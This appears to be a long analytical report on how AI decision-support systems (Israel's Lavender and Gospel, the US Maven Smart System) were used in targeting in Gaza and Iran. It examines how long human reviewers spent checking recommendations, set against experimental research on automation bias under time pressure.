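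The reported dates conflict. The magazines report that the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war, and one officer said the tracking programs held tens of thousands of names only some weeks later. But another officer, E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the mass bombing stopped at about the time the army approved the lists, and the 20-second check applied to far fewer strikes than one would expect from 37,000 names. The officers served in different rooms and may each have seen only part of what happened.

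### The army's replies

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must independently examine each target. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

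The IDF's fullest account of its review process is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026. According to the document, when the Gospel suggests an object to examine, an analyst reviews the basis for the suggestion and any other relevant information, then decides whether the object is a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from that strike. Under the same rules, a person's appearance in Lavender can never be the only basis for treating them as a target.

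A check of the target's sex alone would have broken these rules. The army says its procedures forbid what the officers describe, but it has published nothing that shows how staff applied them in October 2023. It gives no figures for how long analysts took, how many suggestions they rejected or how many analysts there were. Logs with these details would settle much of the argument, and a system that records who approved what would normally keep them.

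Some of the army's statements are also hard to reconcile. It now says that these tools do not generate targets on their own, but in November 2023, when it was advertising the Gospel, it said that the system allowed "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The two statements are consistent if "targets" in the earlier one meant suggestions. Colonel Yoav's lecture is harder to reconcile with the army's account, because ranking people by their likeness to known militants comes very close to predicting whether someone is a militant.

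### Rules against practice

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) argues that the army and the officers may both be telling the truth. In his view, the army describes what engineers designed the tools to do and how the process is supposed to run, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He adds that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second check, and concludes that tools meant to help analysts became a way of validating targets.

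Elliott supports this with the army's announcement that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, had estimated that no more than about 50 lawyers were assigned to the responsible command, working in shifts. Elliott guesses that ten of them were reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had 3.6 targets an hour, or about 17 minutes per target, which he considers too little for a diligent review given the mood that week.

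The calculation is useful, but the number ten is a guess. The army also gave a lower count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, which would raise the average to about 27 minutes. More importantly, by +972's account, the week Elliott examines came before the army approved the use of Lavender's lists. The air force was then working mainly from targets that analysts had added to the target bank over several years, and the army classed half of the targets in its lower count as high-rises and public buildings. His figures are evidence of haste in the first week, but they don't show how officers checked Lavender's names later that month.

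Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, attacked the argument in the comments beneath it. He wrote that armies don't require a lawyer to read every target file, because commanders and their staff learn to apply the law themselves. He had reviewed thousands of files and stopped some strikes that would have killed civilians, though that was in a much slower war. He also objected to basing an accusation of war crimes on unnamed sources whom nobody outside the newsroom can question. Elliott replied that no Israeli ground troops were in Gaza that week, so few of the strikes can have been urgent, and that Israel cites legal review as proof that its air campaign is lawful.

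Cox is right about the lawyers, and his point weakens the 17-minute figure, since an analyst may have carefully examined a target that no lawyer reviewed. But it doesn't answer the officers' complaint about Lavender, which was that analysts had stopped examining the names. A lawyer reviewing those targets later would have had only the analyst's word to rely on.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from mid-2024, takes a middle position. It argues that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy, and that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems.

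### What later reporting added

The Guardian published the officers' accounts at the same time as +972, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared them. The two reports therefore rely on the same six officers and are not separate evidence.

The Washington Post separately interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Three people confirmed that Lavender gives each person a score. Two said the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to back up a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. Both outlets' sources are anonymous, so some people may have talked to both the Post and +972, but the details differ enough to suggest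 that at least some of the Post's sources are new.

The Post's account is less uniform than +972's, with reviews ranging from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is far longer than the 20 seconds +972 reported. Both accounts can be true if some rooms or some weeks were much worse than others, and one of the Post's sources described it that way. He said the staff cut the work in half at the start of the war, which he thought acceptable, and "then they sometimes cut all the work". He described this as happening only some of the time, whereas +972's officers described the check of the target's sex as the standing protocol for junior suspects.

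The Post also found that analysts could open a prediction and see the information behind it, but senior commanders received reports that didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports knew. More time would not have helped commanders check the machine's suggestions, because they couldn't tell which findings came from it. Unit 8200 had meanwhile cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers, and an internal audit found that some of its language software misunderstood key slang, such as Hamas members' use of the word for watermelon to mean a bomb.

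In the same month, The New York Times published an investigation based on accounts from more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped choose or vet targets. According to Country News, the military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after October 7 but said its methods remained lawful. This is the closest the army has come to confirming part of the officers' story, but it concerns only what the rules allowed. The army has not conceded anything about how long anyone spent reviewing a name.

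Outside assessments have mostly dealt with other faults. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticized the information reviewers had, finding that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Sylvia (2025), in an overview of what can be established, treats the Gospel and Lavender as aids for combining intelligence into target profiles, but has to rely on the investigative reports for how the army used them.

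The strength of the evidence for these claims therefore varies widely. The army itself announced that it was producing targets quickly and how many it had struck, and its officer described the scoring in a lecture. Two separate investigations found that staff cut back the checks early in the war and at times confirmed only that the target was male. The 90 percent sample, the lowered thresholds and the 1,200 added names come from the officers who spoke to +972, and the 20-second figure comes from B. alone.

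## How did the United States reach a thousand targets a day, and what became of review?

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. In Kosovo, NATO attacked a little over 900 targets in 78 days. Maven Smart System helped with the Iran strikes, but the number of aircraft and missiles and earlier planning mattered too. Much less is public about how the Iran targets were reviewed than about review in Gaza, where officers described their own work. The evidence on Iran consists mainly of exercise results, strike totals, a vendor's claims and reporting by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven.

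### From one tank to a regional command

Project Maven started in 2017 with software that looked for objects in drone video. Google worked on it but let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, broadcast on March 31, 2026. Drew Cukor, the programme's first director, then turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company. He wanted a single digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click a white dot and get a target's coordinates. Palantir's version of this map became Maven Smart System. Project Maven also includes the recognition algorithms that feed the map, and news reports often call both "Maven".

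The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. Soldiers practised the whole process, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets, while companies revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco says that when soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it.

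Accounts of the first test differ. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an inflatable tank that a Marine missile system hit in late 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes a decommissioned tank and an army rocket launcher on a summer evening that year. There may have been two tests. In Bloomberg's account, the soldiers had only one target to review, and it was on their own base. They had to confirm that the program had found a tank before it alerted the launcher.

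Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in 2024 that the first "digital target pass" in the exercises took 743 minutes and that the corps could now do it in under one. This appears to measure how long a target's data took to reach the unit that would fire, so it is little guide to how long anyone examined the target. After another early exercise, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI targeting, reported that AI had cut decision-making from as much as five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His figure is more relevant to review, and an hour is still a long time to examine a target.

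The system's first large test in a war came in Ukraine in 2022. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson recalls that the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks and that companies retrained them overnight. In one case the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it. The Americans called what they shared "points of interest", and the locations were often slightly imprecise, according to Kraus. The Ukrainians therefore had to decide whether to fire, and presumably had to do some checking of their own first.

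General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when Scarlet Dragon began, took parts of the system with him to Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. By early 2024, Project Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and had helped narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria, according to an official quoted by OODA Loop. At the corps, Kurilla had judged developers more by how efficient targeting became than by whether they met software milestones. Probasco considers this a reason for the project's success. Under this standard, developers could also get credit for saving an officer ten minutes even if the officer had been using that time to review a target.

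### What the software does and what people still do

CSIS and Probasco describe a division of work that is roughly as follows.

| Stage | What Maven Smart System does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone imagery | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Gathering evidence | Puts imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Judge what the evidence means |
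| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike | Pick one |
| Approval | Carries the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| After the strike | Stores the damage assessments | Examine the damage |

Much of the time saved comes from cutting clerical work, which does not make anyone review a target less carefully. Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer of the Department of War, said in March 2026 that staff used to do these jobs in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections from one to another by hand.

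But Manson's reporting suggests that the software replaced more than typing. In another interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), she draws on time she spent with the system's developers in 2023 and 2024. She says people used to take part at six points in the cycle that leads to a strike. With Maven Smart System, computers replaced them at three of those points, and people only supervised at a fourth. That leaves two, and a person still makes the final decision to strike. Manson didn't name the six points in the interview, so it's unclear whether the computers only took over copying data or whether review also lost a check, such as an analyst comparing the target with a second source.

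Central Command has since used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. Manson told Bateman that Claude does not find targets in imagery but speeds up the work around the decision. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told her that such models can look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Analysts used to do that interpretation themselves. An analyst can check a label on a truck by looking at the truck, but checking a paragraph about what a convoy is preparing to do requires going back to the evidence behind it. That takes longer, and a fluent summary makes it tempting to skip.

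CSIS asserts that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can validate the AI's labels on the same screen. This shows that people can check the labels, but not how carefully they do so at any particular speed. CSIS cites no test that measured the quality of the decisions.

### Twenty people and two thousand

In Scarlet Dragon's best-known result, Probasco reports, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many officers regard it as the most efficient in the country's history. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, later said that the team could "match and even exceed" the cell's performance, according to Breaking Defense.

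Probasco interviewed people who built and used the system and watched an exercise in June 2023. Her study is about how the army developed the software, and she deliberately leaves out operational details. She doesn't say whether the small team matched the old cell in number of targets, speed, accuracy or all three. The cell in 2003 was fighting a war in a country full of civilians, while the corps was running exercises against practice targets. An exercise can show that 20 people can move targets through the process quickly, but not how many family homes they would have spotted among the targets.

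If both teams handled the same number of targets in the same number of hours, the 20-person team would spend a hundredth as much staff time on each target as the 2003 team did. Most of the lost time may not have been review, since Cukor recalled that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. If that was true of the whole 2003 cell, its 2,000 people spent as much time on analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. Twenty people who never had to gather data would have a third of that time. So even on assumptions that favour the software, the time for thinking about each target falls by two thirds. This is a rough estimate, because many of the 2,000 were surely not analysts, and good software may help people think faster as well as search faster.

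### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hoped to go further. Probasco reported their goal as 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, but the press gradually changed it. Army Times gave the goal as 1,000 tactical decisions an hour in its text but 1,000 targets an hour in its headline. Polygon Journal's *US Army Explores an AI System Capable of Targeting 1,000 Objectives* said that small teams could strike up to 1,000 targets an hour. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* said that the software can already nominate that many.

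Both versions are wrong in two ways. They present an aim as an existing ability, and they leave out the rejections.

The goal still leaves little time for each decision. One commander who made all the decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divided them up, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If an analyst, a collateral damage specialist, a lawyer and a commander all had to look at every candidate, each of them would have 18 of those seconds, slightly less than B., the Israeli officer, said he spent on a name from Lavender.

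One American officer estimated his own pace at 30 targets an hour without Maven and 80 with it, or 120 seconds per target without it and 45 with it. At the faster pace, 13 such officers could make 1,000 decisions in an hour, and at the slower one it would take 34. The army could therefore reach its goal without anyone working faster than he says he already does, if one person's look at each target is enough.

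Whether he reviews targets less carefully than before depends on how he used to spend the other 75 seconds. He may be just as careful if he spent them switching between programs, but he has given up part of the review if he spent some of them reading about the target or wondering whether the label was right. His speed, which was estimated rather than timed, can't show which is true. To find out, someone would have to put known mistakes in his queue and count how many he caught at each pace.

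### The strike counts from Iran

Central Command and the Trump administration published running totals during the war. These are the main ones.

| Date | Targets struck since February 28 | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | CSIS |
| March 11 | 5,500 | An update by Central Command's commander, cited by CSET |
| Podcast published March 27 | 7,800 | Bateman and Manson |
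| March 31 | 11,000 | Democracy Now! |
| Interview published April 9 | More than 12,000 | Hendrix |

All of these numbers come from the government that carried out the strikes. The third and fifth are from interviews that may have taken place some days before publication, so they can't give a reliable daily rate. The others can, and they show that the United States struck a thousand targets a day only at the start of the war. After the first day, it struck about 4,500 targets in 11 days, or roughly 410 a day. Over the next 20 days it struck another 5,500, or 275 a day.

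CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. Although software can shorten a queue of requests, it can't increase the number of aircraft in the air. Manson cautioned both Hendrix and Democracy Now! against attributing the 1,000 strikes to AI alone.

The later pace of 275 targets a day would not by itself have forced reviewers to rush. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have about 52 minutes per target, minus the time spent on candidates they reject. None of these accounts gives the number of people Central Command assigned to the work. Each target could have had hours of attention from a larger staff, or only a few minutes if the staff had shrunk because the software made people seem unnecessary.

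### How many targets were ready before the war?

The first day's total, though the most quoted figure, is the least useful for judging review under pressure, because staff may have reviewed many of those targets before the war began. Neither Central Command nor the administration appears to have said how many of the 1,000 came from existing folders. Manson told Bateman she supposed some of the campaign's targets were dynamic, but she gave no number.

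The only hint about advance work comes from Palantir, which sells the software. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in March 2026 that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months. For the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If those two weeks fell before the war started on February 28, one planner had already prepared about 2,000 targets, more than enough for the first day.

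By Sankar's numbers, 50 people working for six months spent about 1,300 weeks of labor on the 1,000 targets, or more than a week on each. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have five minutes for each of the 2,000. Nobody could establish in five minutes what a building is, who lives in it and what a bomb would do to it, so either other people did most of that work or the planner was arranging targets that analysts had already studied. Sankar's account of 2003 differs from the one in the Scarlet Dragon comparison, which puts more than 2,000 people in a single cell. He and Probasco are probably describing different jobs. Without an independent record of either, his claim is best treated as advertising that may contain some truth.

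Sankar also said the software makes American troops "50 times more productive than the adversary". He didn't explain how Palantir measured the adversary's productivity.

The share of targets prepared before the war matters more as the fighting goes on, because a force can run out of them, as NATO did in Kosovo. If American planners had only a few thousand target folders on Iran, by the middle of March they were finding and reviewing most targets during the war. If they had 12,000, they may have had little new to review beyond checking that each target still matched its folder. The published totals fit both possibilities.

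### Five thousand targets a day

Another number from Manson's reporting has circulated in several forms. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS, citing Manson's book, says an anonymous NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in "targeting speed". Some outlets have written that the United States can hit 5,000 targets a day or has done so.

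American forces did not strike 5,000 targets in any single day of the war in Iran, so it is unclear what that figure refers to. The military took 12 days to reach 5,500 targets, and it presented the first day's total of just over 1,000 as an achievement. The official who supplied the fivefold figure also worked for the agency that produces Maven's recognition models, and neither GZERO nor CSIS describes a test supporting it.

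The word "process" could mean almost anything from drawing a box around a truck to having a lawyer read the file. At 45 seconds each, 5,000 targets would take one person 62.5 hours, so six people on 12-hour shifts could process them in a day. At an hour each, the work would take more than 400 people. If processing includes review, going from 1,000 to 5,000 targets with the same staff cuts the average time per target by four fifths. If it only means that software sorts the candidates and puts them on a map, reviewers might still look at 200 and ignore the rest. In that case, the language models would have changed which targets people review, but perhaps not how long they spend on each one.

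### What the reviewers see

The officer who told Manson how he accepted Maven's conclusions in quick succession was an artillery targeter, according to GZERO Media. He doubted the software at first but later came to accept it, and he could see little of why it had flagged each target. Experience with the software seems to have shortened his check, as it did for B. in Gaza, even though that experience gave neither man any information about the particular target he was checking.

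The comparison is limited because B. was describing checks made before real strikes, while neither GZERO nor Kraus connects the American account to the war with Iran or makes clear what clicking "accept" did. The click may only have confirmed that a shape in a photograph was a tank, leaving someone else to decide whether to strike. A quick click would then be less alarming, although the next person would probably assume that somebody had checked the image properly.

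On March 11, the day of the 5,500 count, Admiral Cooper of Central Command gave his assurance that people always make the final decision. The officer's account is consistent with this, because a person makes the decision whether they click "accept" after a few seconds or spend an hour on it. Cooper was answering the fear that machines choose whom to kill by themselves, and he did not say how long people take to decide.

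His command has also been careful in describing the software's output. A spokesperson told Manson that AI tools help generate "points of interest", the phrase American officers used in Ukraine for locations they passed to Ukrainian forces, who decided whether to fire. In Iran the US military both found the points of interest and struck them, so any further checking had to happen within its own chain of command.

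No one appears to have published measurements of review time from the war with Iran. Manson, who has reported on the system for longer than almost anyone outside the government, told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target before anyone could judge whether decisions are adequately vetted. According to GZERO, she also said that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Her warning is serious because she has unusual access, but it is a judgement, and she hasn't been able to publish how long reviews take.

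### The hearing of September 2026

Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that three witnesses raised the same problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in Congress, on September 16, 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge what the system recommends. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems at once could spot a wrong recommendation quickly enough to stop it. Her example of decision times shrinking from hours to minutes came from Ukraine, so it is not evidence about Iran.

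Time was one of the three things on Mysyshyn's list, and Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, concentrated on the other two. He told the commission that small changes in input can make statistical AI give very different answers, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation. An extra ten minutes would do little for a reviewer who can't find out why the software flagged a building. Chapa wanted special training for people who work with targeting systems, and asked Congress to consider whether anyone could audit a system's decisions later.

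Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a faster process makes it hard to tell whether a person exercised real judgment before a strike. She added that the military has little ability to tell whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece, reports that when people pressed the Department of War about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. The department is also investigating whether Maven had a role in the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

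The offices that might answer such questions have become weaker. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that its programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting.

It is odd that the department can't say whether AI contributed to a strike, because people told Manson that every piece of data in Maven Smart System is tagged and that investigators can follow everything that happens in it. The software also sends strike requests to the people who approve them. If it records when an officer opens and answers each request, the department could calculate an upper limit on his review time for every target in the war. The actual review time could be shorter, because an officer may leave a request open while he is on the telephone about a different one.

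## What does time pressure do to people who check a machine's recommendation?

Records of how long officers kept strike requests open would not show how haste affected their judgement, but psychologists have studied that question since the 1990s, mostly outside the armed forces. Several of their experiments suggest that hurried people accept more of a machine's mistakes. The few experiments with soldiers suggest the opposite, although none of those soldiers had a superior demanding more targets.

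### Why accepting is the cheap choice

A reviewer can accept a recommendation with a click, while checking it means opening the imagery, finding a second source and comparing the two. A reviewer who has time for everything can ignore this difference, but under time pressure every check uses minutes needed for the rest of the queue.

If a reviewer at least glances at every candidate, the number he can check properly is:

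full checks = (working time − candidates × time per glance) ÷ (time per full check − time per glance)

Suppose a glance takes 15 seconds, a full check takes 10 minutes and a shift lasts 12 hours. With 100 candidates, a reviewer can fully check 71 and glance at the rest. With 1,000 he can fully check 48, and with 2,000 only 22. Both the number and the share of full checks fall because the glances take up more of the shift.

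The effort of correcting a machine can have the same effect as a deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

Rejecting a candidate target unread is as quick as accepting it, so time pressure alone doesn't favour approval, but reviewers have other reasons to approve. If the software is usually right, a reviewer who has to guess will make fewer mistakes by accepting, though this won't necessarily kill the fewest civilians. Approving a target also sends it to the next stage without the questions that a rejection tends to prompt.

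Under stress, people can also wrongly reject a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer.

Time pressure also changes what a reviewer considers. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research in which stress narrowed people's attention, so that they used less of the information in front of them. It also describes anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they meet and adjust it as they think, but stop adjusting sooner when hurried.

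In a target queue, the first answer a reviewer sees is usually the software's label, such as "rocket store". The evidence for that label is probably already on the screen, because the software used it. Evidence against it, such as a delivery van that comes every morning, may be in last week's video, where someone has to look for it. A shorter review therefore mostly cuts the search for evidence that the label is wrong.

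After a run of correct recommendations, the next check seems even less worthwhile. B., the Israeli officer who described the 20-second check, said staff stopped checking after seeing that Lavender was right most of the time. That was reasonable up to a point, since a system's record is evidence about its next answer. But reviewers can only learn from mistakes they are told about, and by the officers' account, nobody was reporting any to B.

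### Where the idea came from

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about automation bias in the 1990s. Researchers divide the errors it causes into two kinds. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a family home that the software flagged as a rocket store. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine raised no alert, such as a school next door that the software didn't mark.

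In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings applied the idea to time-critical military decisions. She later wrote about moral buffering. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes it as an often unconscious way of avoiding guilt by sharing responsibility with a machine. This gives a reviewer a second motive, besides saving time, to accept the machine's recommendation.

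### Experiments with a clock

Swaroop and his co-authors tested the effect of time pressure by asking people recruited online to act as doctors for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed symptoms and rules, and participants had to choose the best of several medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a workable but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the other 20 percent. Some participants saw its advice with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

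In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes each. Half worked without a clock. The others saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. The accuracy score was 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a second-rate one and 0 for a wrong one.

| Help from the AI | Clock | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Poor recommendations followed |
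|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | |
| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

When people saw the advice and the puzzle together, time pressure raised the share of poor recommendations they followed from 41 to 59 percent. A difference this large would be unlikely if time pressure had no effect (p = 0.008), but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 45 people. People under time pressure took 41 seconds, although the recommended time was 60.

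Hurried people scored 0.51 without AI and 0.74 with it, so a commander whose staff have to hurry has a good reason to want the software. But the recommendations alone would have scored 0.70. People who checked them added 0.04 to that score when they were hurried, compared with 0.07 when they were not.

Average accuracy barely fell under time pressure, but the average doesn't reflect how many more puzzles people solved. In 20 minutes, an unhurried person solved about 16 puzzles, about six of them with poor advice, and followed that advice two or three times. A hurried person solved about 29, nearly twelve of them with poor advice, and followed it about seven times. Hurried people therefore followed poor advice more than two and a half times as often in the same working time.

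An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a less clear result. The same participants worked with and without a clock in alternating five-minute blocks. They followed 56 percent of the poor recommendations with the clock and 51 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked against the clock kept up much the same pace after it disappeared, so the researchers designed the larger experiment to avoid this problem.

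A newer study from medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), measured how far 28 people judging pathology cases moved towards an AI's advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The increase is a little less than half the typical spread between participants. People with more clinical experience relied on the AI less. The scale doesn't separate good advice from bad, so the result shows greater reliance but not necessarily more mistakes.

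*Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as settled that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools, citing seven studies as robust evidence. One of the seven, the alien experiment, found a clear effect only at the second attempt. *Offloading Score* also tested a new measure of reliance by giving 20 programmers one hour and another 20 four hours to build a web application. The researchers expected a higher score in the one-hour group and took that as a sign that the measure was valid, so the experiment can't also serve as an independent test of the effect.

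Results also depend on when the pressure comes. Swaroop's team cites work by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time to look at a case before answering didn't consistently make them rely on the AI more, but having less time to reconsider after the advice usually made them rely on it less. Anchoring would explain both this and the alien experiment, because hurried people stay with whichever answer came first, whether they formed it themselves or saw it on the machine's screen when they started.

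### What soldiers and cadets did

Kahn's team surveyed 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared their answers with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had taken the same survey in 2022. Each person decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five untimed practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with limits of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after giving an initial answer, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

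Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, and members of the public did so in 9 percent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The researchers' estimates for trials with wrong advice, from a statistical model, are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

The public may have deferred more because they were worse at the task. They identified 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets identified 77 percent. The gap in deference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were surveyed three years later than the public, and the extra time to get used to AI tools could also have made a difference.

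Kahn's team also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably greatly overstate algorithm aversion. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a person switched to it, so a cadet who had already given the same answer as the AI could not be counted as following it.

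The trial counts suggest that many of the trials classed as rejections of correct advice were ones in which the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start. Four of the nine versions of the trial used AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. About half of the 516, or 258, would have had correct advice, and the researchers classed 229 of these as rejections. Cadets who got 77 percent right in practice can hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of how often each group followed wrong advice.

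The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Deferring more to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but a unit that tells its reviewers a system is reliable can expect fewer of them to question it.

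The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used Israeli personnel and a replica of a real AI decision support system for targeting. It was published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. According to its abstract, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

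Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though he calls their work "a single study with clear limitations".

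The Australian Army paid for a third experiment, which Dobos and his co-authors ran in August and September 2024. Eighty-one trainee officers each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner protecting a patrol and had to decide whether to shoot a person on the screen. The person might hold a rifle or a camera, for example, and wear military or civilian clothes. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

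Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. In one series of clips, trainees made the right decision much less often when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels made no detectable difference. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and they accept that this warning may have led trainees to ignore the labels.

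These studies tested more than 2,300 soldiers and cadets, and none found the ready deference that critics of AI targeting often assume. Shereshevsky complains that scholars repeat this assumption so often without evidence that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, and he is right that it is weaker than it sounds. Anyone who attributes the approvals in Gaza to a natural tendency to defer to machines has to explain why 2,015 Israeli personnel did the opposite when using a copy of a real system.

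### What the experiments leave out

*Black Box Warfare* compares trust in software with trust in people, but it doesn't show whether reviewers were careful enough with either. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 80 percent of those that software recommends. That would show algorithm aversion, but they might still be approving far too many of both. Similarly, a person who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender might spend 15 on a name from a colleague.

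Participants in the Israeli experiments were also most sceptical when they expected many civilian deaths. B. did his 20-second check before anyone examined the collateral damage. If he didn't yet know how many civilians a strike might kill, he lacked the information that made participants more sceptical.

At West Point, the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In the alien experiment, people who worked in that order followed fewer of the AI's mistakes when they were hurried. A reviewer with a target list can't really avoid seeing the machine's answer first, because a file enters the queue only if the software flags it. The West Point study also can't show how time pressure affected the cadets, because all of them worked under it.

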